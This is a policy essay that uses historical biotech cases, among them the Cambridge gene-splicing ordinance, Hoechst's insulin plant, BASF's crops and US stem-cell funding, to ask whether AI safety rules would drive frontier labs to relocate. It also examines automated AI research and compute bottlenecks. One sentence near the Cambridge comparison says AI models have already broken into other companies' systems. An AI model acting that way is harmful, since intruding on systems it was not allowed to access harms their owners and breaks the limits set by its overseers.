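No government had restricted research at Tesla, Oracle or Palantir when they moved their headquarters, but biologists have faced such restrictions several times. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1976, a German court halted work on an insulin plant in 1989, and from 2001 the US government refused to pay for research on new lines of human embryonic stem cells. These cases are older than the AI laws, so we know far more about who left.

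### Gene-splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Gene-splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins genetic material from different organisms. For example, a biologist can put a human gene into a bacterium so that the bacterium makes a human protein. In 1976 Harvard planned to renovate a laboratory for genetic and viral research that needed extra safety measures. Some of its biologists objected, and the city of Cambridge held public hearings in June, according to Cambridge Day. In July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it.

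In the meantime, a review board of mostly ordinary residents studied the risks. Early in 1977 it proposed strict safety controls, which the council turned into an ordinance. The ordinance made the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biology, legally binding in the city. It also added some local requirements and banned the most hazardous class of experiments.

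At least one team went abroad for a few weeks. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which then required the highest level of containment. Cambridge didn't allow such laboratories, so his team went to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated it. Scientists working with Genentech, a new company near San Francisco, got bacteria to make human insulin that year. They didn't need to move because they had built the gene from chemicals, which the strict rules for natural human DNA didn't cover.

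Gilbert also helped to found Biogen, a Swiss company, which announced plans in late 1980 to locate in East Cambridge. In 1981 the council extended the ordinance to private firms by eight votes to one and made them share the cost of enforcement, as The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported. Biogen had already said it would be happy to follow the NIH guidelines, and it opened a laboratory in the city in 1982. Alfred Vellucci had cast the only vote against the extension because he didn't want such work in the city at all. But he came to the ribbon-cutting and, according to *From Controversy to Cure*, now had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes".

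*Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that Cambridge's ordinance, the most restrictive in the country, created an unexpectedly business-friendly environment and anchored the industry in the city. The historian Robin Scheffler gives a plausible reason in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*. Lenders and property developers needed some assurance before investing in laboratories for the long term, and settled rules provided it. Without those rules, a council that had already stopped research once might have done so again.

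Biogen's choice is notable because it could easily have gone elsewhere. The ordinance applied only to work done in one small city, and Biogen hadn't built anything there yet. The company could have rented space in a suburb without such rules, and its scientists could still have driven to MIT for seminars.

But the ordinance probably burdened the company very little. University scientists with federal grants had to follow the NIH guidelines anyway, and Biogen was willing to. The NIH also relaxed the guidelines repeatedly from 1978, as the feared accidents didn't happen, and Cambridge generally followed. Under the 1993 text in the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), a federal amendment counted as approved if the city's health commissioner didn't act on it within sixty days.

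Cambridge had other attractions, including Harvard, MIT and old industrial land close to both. The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023) describes a developer who concentrated on land in the city and became the largest developer of biotechnology research property east of the Mississippi. The Bay Area became a biotechnology centre of similar importance although few of its towns had an ordinance like Cambridge's, so clear local rules can't have been necessary for a cluster. The history supports only the claim that a strict-sounding local rule didn't drive companies out of a place they had good reasons to choose.

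### Hoechst's insulin plant

In 1984 Hoechst, a large German chemical and drug company, applied to make human insulin with engineered bacteria in Frankfurt. It had sold insulin made at the same site since 1923, according to Industriepark Höchst. The $40 million project had three stages: growing the bacteria, extracting an insulin precursor from them, and turning it into insulin. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* reported that the state authorities approved the second stage, then reversed their decision.

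A group of citizens sued, and in 1989 a court in the state of Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building its test plant. The judges held that nobody could build or operate such a plant until parliament passed a law specifically allowing the use of gene technology (Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*). Parliament passed one in 1990 that set safety levels and a procedure for approving installations. Germany's *Genetic Engineering Act* (1993), the revised version, made the procedure quicker and let companies start some low-risk work after only notifying the authorities.

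Hoechst began producing engineered human insulin in 1998, 14 years after it had applied. The courts weren't responsible for the whole delay, because the law had allowed such plants since 1990. Meanwhile, its American competitor Eli Lilly, which had launched engineered human insulin in 1982, sold it to German patients. Germany had restricted production of the insulin but not its sale, so Hoechst could have avoided the restriction by building the plant abroad. It stayed in Frankfurt despite losing years of sales, and later expanded there.

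Hoechst's drug business and Pfizer built a separate plant for inhalable insulin in the city in 1998 and 1999, creating 200 jobs, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Sanofi later took over the business and was still altering its insulin plant on the old site in 2017 (State of Hesse, *Genehmigungsbescheid*, 2017).

### German laboratories in the United States

German companies were quicker to set up research abroad than to move factories. In 1981 Hoechst agreed to give Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston about $70 million over ten years for a molecular biology department. Bayer made an engineered blood-clotting protein in Berkeley, California. BASF opened a biotechnology research centre in Massachusetts around 1990, and scientists there helped develop adalimumab (Humira), which later became the world's best-selling medicine.

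Not all of these moves were attempts to escape German law. Hoechst signed its Boston agreement three years before it applied for the insulin plant, mainly to learn from American molecular biologists. Bayer had owned its Berkeley site since the 1970s, and Berkeley had its own gene-splicing ordinance. BASF is the most plausible example of a company leaving because of German law, since it chose Massachusetts while the legal position in Germany was still unsettled, but the move also gave it access to the scientists around Boston.

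The number of small German biotechnology firms rose from under 100 in the mid-1990s to more than 300 by 2000. The lighter 1993 law probably helped, as did federal grants and a stock-market boom. Public hostility to engineered medicines had also weakened by then, so we can't infer from the recovery how much the earlier law alone had held the industry back.

### BASF's crops

Germans remained much more hostile to genetically engineered crops than to medicines. In 2005 the American seed company Monsanto went to court to force the German authorities to decide on its insect-resistant maize (Hofmann, 2005, *Seven years lost for genetic engineering*). BASF waited 13 years for EU approval of its engineered potato, Amflora, which came in 2010.

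In January 2012 BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina. It would also close two smaller sites and stop developing crops intended only for Europe. BASF expected a net loss of 140 European jobs, though it kept laboratories in Berlin and Ghent. It blamed the decision on a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians.

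Europe's approval rules covered engineered crops wherever they were developed, so moving to Raleigh didn't help BASF sell its engineered potato there. The company gave up on the European market and moved closer to farmers who could plant its seeds, in an area where it already had an agricultural office and competitors had laboratories. Hostility to engineered crops had slowed approvals in Europe, leaving BASF with hardly any customers there. A looser German law on laboratory work would have done little to change that.

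This is an example of how a market-triggered rule can eventually move research, even though moving doesn't escape the rule. This can happen only if the market is almost closed and there is a better one elsewhere.

### Roger Pedersen and the stem-cell scientists who stayed

Human embryonic stem cells come from early embryos and can grow into any type of tissue. Extracting them usually destroys the embryo, so many Americans objected to paying for the research. On 9 August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells kept growing in the laboratory. He promised more than sixty eligible lines, but five years later only 21 had approval.

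The policy did not restrict private or state money. Scientists who used that money for new lines had to keep the work physically separate from anything with federal funding, and the duplication was expensive. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego stayed in the country but told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his effort in the field.

Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was the best-known scientist to leave. In July 2001, before Bush's announcement, he said he would move to the University of Cambridge in England, where he could work "with public support" (Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001)). The NIH had suspended consideration of his grant application that April, and he told Vaughan (2012) that he worried about depending entirely on a grant tied to one company, Geron.

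Pedersen took a pay cut of about 50%, according to Manier's *A refreshing change of climate* (2007). His team stayed at UCSF, which moved it to a former dental laboratory in a shopping centre, where it continued under another scientist, Susan Fisher (Technology Networks, *Nobel Prize Rockets Stem Cell Program to New Heights*).

Few others followed. Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) found "no stampede" a year later, although Britain was soon offering a stem-cell centre worth £16.5 million with Pedersen as director (Hunter, in *UK to open stem cell center*). By 2007 Pedersen described the flow of Americans to his centre as "more of a brain trickle than a brain drain". He also thought there had been an "invisible brain drain", because young researchers who hadn't moved had told him that they had chosen less controversial fields than stem-cell research.

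### Job offers and intentions

Aaron Levine, then at Princeton, surveyed American stem-cell scientists in autumn 2005 and other biomedical researchers a few months later. He received usable answers from 365 of the 1,033 stem-cell scientists he contacted and from 1,029 of the other researchers. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports that 34% of the stem-cell scientists who led laboratories thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of other laboratory heads.

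Stem-cell scientists in states with restrictive laws rated their likelihood of leaving about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, after Levine accounted for age, tenure and some other differences.

The heads of stem-cell laboratories were also 1.6 times as likely as those in other fields to have had a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad, according to a letter by Levine excerpted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?* quotes Levine's warning that there were too few foreign offers "to draw firm conclusions".

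Levine didn't track which of the scientists he surveyed moved, and some may have declined offers or changed their minds about leaving. Universities may also have made more offers because the field was new and fashionable. His results do make it unlikely that scientists stayed only because nobody wanted to hire them.

### How far American research fell

*An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found 132 articles published by the end of 2004 that had used or produced human embryonic stem cells. It compared the journals of 108 articles from 2002 to 2004. Of these, 32 came from American teams, 53 from teams abroad and 23 from international collaborations. The American articles appeared in more influential journals on average, and new American institutions were entering the field about as readily as foreign ones. Of the 50 organisations that published their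 first such article in 2004, 21 were in the United States.

Those counts show that America produced less than the rest of the world combined, but not that the policy was responsible. As Levine (2008) pointed out, policy is only one of many influences on research output. To isolate it, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared stem cells with another field:

1. They took 16 important articles on human embryonic stem cells, and 51 on RNA interference, a method for switching genes off. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, and Bush's policy affected only stem cells.
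2. For each year they counted later articles that cited these works, and separated American from foreign ones.
3. They used the trend in RNA interference to estimate how American stem-cell research would have fared if nothing had changed. This allowed for the general growth of science in countries such as China.

| Period | American follow-up research compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
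| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear difference |

In 2002 and 2003, American scientists produced about 41 articles for every 100 that the comparison implied. Their output then recovered, almost completely at the 25 leading universities. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of articles Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. Furman and colleagues can't separate the effect of the policy from that of the uncertainty before it, which had already led Pedersen to leave.

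*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,847 articles published by 2010 and found no significant overall effect on America. The two results can be reconciled because most articles in the larger sample date from after 2003, so a deep fall in the early years, when there were few articles anywhere, hardly affects the total. The paper also finds a lag in those years.

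Their comparison with other countries shows the effect of a harsher rule more clearly. They classed ten countries, including Germany, Japan and France, as constrained, usually because the law there forbade research on these cells.

| Share of articles by authors' country | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
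| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The constrained countries had less than half the share that their work in the other two fields would suggest. Their share may have shrunk because scientists switched fields or because other countries expanded, so the table doesn't show that German biologists emigrated. But bans evidently had a much larger effect than the American limit on funding.

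### California's research fund

In November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which promised $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Fear of losing more scientists like Pedersen was a driving force behind it, according to Vaughan, who worked for Stanford's stem-cell institute. Lawsuits delayed the money, and the first grants, worth $12.1 million, came in April 2006.

The promise seems to have had an effect before then. In Levine's survey, 34% of the job offers that stem-cell scientists reported were in California, compared with 11% in other fields. He also asked scientists outside New Jersey to rate their interest in working there. The average was 3.0 out of ten, rising to 6.9 if the state adopted a proposed $380 million programme.

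When Levine asked laboratory heads to choose the most important factor in a move, 37% chose the strength of the network of collaborators and only 15% chose state funding, both of which California offered.

Vakili and colleagues found that from about 2007, publications grew quickly in the states that had funded the research early and declined in those that never did. California eventually produced 30% of America's articles in the field. State money can't explain the start of the national recovery, because very little of it had arrived by 2004. But it seems to have shifted research between states, which suggests that a subsidy from Texas could draw some AI research out of California even if California's safety rules gave nobody a reason to leave.

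### Where frontier AI stands

| Case | Kind of limit | What would have to move | Rival location | What the rule covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing in Cambridge | Short moratorium, then a procedure | Small laboratories | Nearby towns | The work |
| Hoechst's insulin | Court order, then a procedure | A large plant | Countries already making engineered insulin | The work |
| BASF's crops | Slow approval | Offices and small laboratories | North Carolina | The product |
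| American stem cells | Limit on federal money | Small laboratories | Britain, later California | Money for the work |
| Frontier AI under today's laws | Disclosure, audits and, in the EU, risk reduction | Research staff; large data centres if a lab leaves the country | Other states or London for staff; nowhere comparable for compute | Mainly the product |

Today's AI laws are milder than the German procedure in that they don't make a lab wait for permission. An affirmative safety requirement would be much closer to that procedure, and its effect would depend heavily on how quickly reviews were done. A lab could probably tolerate a few weeks of review, but a delay anything like Hoechst's would amount to a ban, since competitors would release several generations of models in the meantime.

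Hoechst's willingness to wait is poor evidence that an AI lab would stay. Hoechst also sold dyes, plastics and other medicines, so it could do without engineered insulin for years. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their newest models, so they would have much more reason to leave if a slow procedure applied only to work done in one place.

The labs' researchers could move as Pedersen did, and even more easily, because they need little more than a computer and a visa, while biologists have to take cell lines and equipment with them. But the labs also depend on large facilities, as Hoechst did. Their data centres are far larger than any insulin plant, though they tie the labs to the United States rather than to California in particular.

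A rival country could set up a good stem-cell centre for about $30 million, a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab spends on compute. Moving a whole frontier lab abroad is therefore probably harder than the biology cases suggest, though they may be a fair guide to how easily individual researchers could move.

The stem cell case could also mislead in the other direction. American scientists recovered largely because they found other funders for the same work, which Bush's policy allowed. Private funding can't exempt an AI lab from a safety law. If a state banned certain training runs, a lab would have to stop them, break the law or do them elsewhere, and the American recovery is little evidence of which it would choose.

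Most of the AI rules cover products, as the European rules on crops did. BASF left after years of being able to sell almost nothing in Europe. The AI labs still sell there and would have to lose most of that business before their position resembled BASF's. Even then, a lab would have reason to follow its customers only if being near them mattered, and it can serve most of them over the internet.

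Cambridge is the most encouraging precedent for supporters of AI safety rules, but its rules became less burdensome over time. Biologists spliced genes for years without the disasters people had feared, and regulators relaxed the rules. AI regulators may well do the opposite, because AI models are becoming more capable and have already broken into other companies' systems. Biogen could expect the burden in Cambridge to shrink after it had built its laboratory, but a lab that signs a long lease in San Francisco has to allow for stricter rules later.

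## Whether automated AI research would loosen the ties

In the biotechnology cases, people did the research, so it moved only when they did. AI labs now give a growing part of their research to agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer. Moving agents to another country doesn't require visas or uprooting families. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as envisioning "a whole research lab in a data center".

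An essay in Inference Magazine argues that automated AI research will make companies more mobile, and compares AI with the shipping container. As agents do more of a company's thinking, more of its labour can "hop between datacentres", and the company depends less on local specialists. Companies would then choose locations mainly for inference compute (the compute that runs finished models), light regulation and cheap electricity. The essay gives no dates for this general trend, and accepts that know-how and specialised equipment could keep much research where it is at first.

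But compute also holds a lab in place. If chips do more of the research, a lab needs more of them and more power to run them. It needs the US government's permission to take them abroad, and even at home it can't put them wherever it likes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

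Automation could therefore loosen a lab's tie to San Francisco while tightening its tie to the United States. The size of both effects depends on how much research AI agents can do and how many chips they need.

### How much research agents do

Anthropic rates its own research and development on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic's Claude models "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where the AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction.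 No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

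The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. That is roughly three-quarters of an average Bay Area technology worker's pay, so the agents are already a large cost compared with salaries.

Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The two groups do different work, so Anthropic's staff may have gained more. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's claims about earlier models, warns that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

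Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could already be accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. They roughly calculated that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They took the fourfold gain at face value and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% a point, which they consider an overestimate. METR's survey figures would give only 2% to 4%. However, the gain per point seems to be rising, so they don't rule out it reaching 15% soon.

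Forecasts differ widely too. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided. In August 2025, METR asked a different question, whether the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Experts gave that a 20% chance, and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave it 8%.

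### What automation does to the cost of leaving

In the condition for leaving, f × C > A + M/T, the agglomeration rent A was a fixed sum. To see how automation changes it, we can write it as

A = s × a × V

where V is the yearly value of the lab's research, s is the share of that value that comes from people, and a is the proportion of their contribution that depends on being in the cluster. In an invented example, V is $10 billion and a is 12.5%. The lab spreads its moving cost over four years.

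| | s = 0.8 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agglomeration rent, per year | $1 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Threshold if only staff move (M = $2 billion) | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Threshold if the lab must also replace its compute (M = $8 billion) | $3 billion | $2.25 billion |

Automation halves the threshold for a move from San Francisco to Austin, because the lab can keep using the same data centres. For a lab that has to leave its chips behind, the threshold is $2.25 billion even after automation, well above the original $1.5 billion. The $8 billion figure is probably far too low for a lab with supply contracts as large as Anthropic's.

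Nobody has measured s. Anthropic's 26% comes from an index of how far AI carries out the work, not how much the work is worth, so it doesn't imply that people contribute the other 74%. People may still make the most valuable decisions, and they can also hold up everything else. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic. If agents did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most ten times as fast, and any further gain would have to come from the part people do.

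The other numbers would change too. If automation raised V to $40 billion, the rent would return to $1 billion even at s = 0.2. The remaining staff might also gain more from the cluster than the average engineer did, because they would choose research directions and could learn a lot from rivals' experts nearby.

A small staff would be cheaper to move, though. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. If moving so few people cost $200 million, the threshold in the example would fall to $0.3 billion. The lab would then gain by moving if that let it completely avoid a delay costing $400 million a year. That delay wouldn't justify a move at any threshold in the table.

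Under a purely market-triggered rule, f is still zero, however few people the lab employs. But such a rule doesn't cover models that a lab uses only internally, and automated research makes such use more valuable. A state might respond by regulating work done inside its borders. If California's rule depended on where the model runs, it wouldn't cover agents running in Indiana, even if the people directing them were in San Francisco. SB 53's duty to report on internal use largely avoids this problem because it isn't tied to where a model runs.

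A lab can also get round a narrow restriction without relocating. On 7 August OpenAI tightened security around Astra, then its most capable model, and required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI imposed this restriction on itself, and it lasted only a week in the data, but a law covering only the largest models might have a similar effect.

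### Can chips replace researchers?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a lab to use 2% more compute per employee. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, an extra researcher is useless without extra compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate is 2.58 in one version of their model, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes, but −0.10 in the other, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and makes them almost perfect complements.

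The two versions differ in what they assume a lab is buying. In the first, it buys raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Labs responded by using far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. In the second, it buys experiments close in size to its newest model. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute got cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if researchers couldn't do without them.

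The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research compute was always one third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, though the categories may not match exactly. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, it would do little harm, but if the true ratio changed over time, the assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier-size experiments a lab could run never changed.

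Whitfill and Wu say their results are qualitatively similar in every check. But when they calculated compute prices differently, their estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, just below 1, the threshold under which inputs are complements.

Small differences in this range matter a great deal. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold because compute is fixed. If compute and labour have equal weight in the formula, the limit is 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity.

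| Elasticity | Greatest possible speed-up from unlimited AI researchers, with experimental compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.89 | About 270 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Suppose a lab left the United States and could take or replace only a tenth of its experimental compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would progress at no more than a fifth of its old pace, however many agents it ran. At 0.83, it could in principle progress three times as fast as before if it ran unlimited agents, but in practice it couldn't, because agents need chips too.

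Later work has mostly added reasons to expect a bottleneck. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put compute at about two-thirds of research spending. Even at an elasticity of exactly 1, that share would cut the estimated returns to adding AI researchers by a factor of three, below the level at which progress could keep accelerating by itself.

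Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggest that two changes could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs, so growth in compute may have driven much of what looked like better software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats this dependence on scale as a compute bottleneck for automated research.

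Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more optimistic about research with few chips. He catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Half would have been possible with only eight H100 chips. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because an idea can take little compute to develop and still be useful only in a very large training run. An exiled lab with few chips might keep having good ideas that it couldn't fully use.

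The disagreement is unresolved. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model from October, leaves out experimental compute, though it notes that this could be a strong complement to research labour.

### Why copying the weights isn't enough

A model's weights are the most portable valuable asset a lab owns. Labs rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with two trillion weights stored at two bytes each would take up 4 terabytes. A 1-gigabit connection could transfer it in about nine hours, and a 10-gigabit one in under an hour.

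A copy of an AI's weights is of little use without chips to run it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a lab can run equals its inference compute times the efficiency of its algorithms, divided by the compute each AI researcher needs. Copying the weights does not change any of these three quantities.

In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Raj. If Anthropic copied Claude to a country where it had only 1% of the chips those agents used, it could run about 300 agents there. It would need many more chips to serve its customers, and even more to train a successor before its rivals overtook it.

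A thief who wanted to run only a few copies for hacking would need far less compute, so the portability of weights is a more serious problem for security than for relocation.

The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability also falls over time, by two-thirds each year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer with one twenty-seventh of the compute used to train today's best model could match it in three years. If efficiency improved only about 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for small-scale training, it would take about eight. The developer would be well behind the frontier by then, but a rule meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading could lose much of its effect even if no frontier lab had moved.

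### What would show the ties loosening

Some of the changes in the table would weaken a lab's tie to California, and others its tie to the United States.

| Observation | Tie that would be weakening | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A lab cuts its San Francisco research staff and goes on releasing leading models | California | OpenAI and Anthropic are taking more office space there |
| Agents choose research directions and finish long tasks without help | California | People set OpenAI's priorities and often have to intervene |
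| Researchers given much smaller compute budgets at random make nearly as much progress | United States | Ho and Whitfill have proposed such experiments |
| A lab moves much of its research compute abroad and keeps pace with its rivals | United States | The American share of new AI compute rose to 78% in the first half of the year |

Staff cuts in San Francisco would be weak evidence by themselves, because a lab running out of money would make them too. They would be stronger evidence if the lab kept pace with its rivals for a year or two afterwards. Even that wouldn't show that it could manage with fewer chips.
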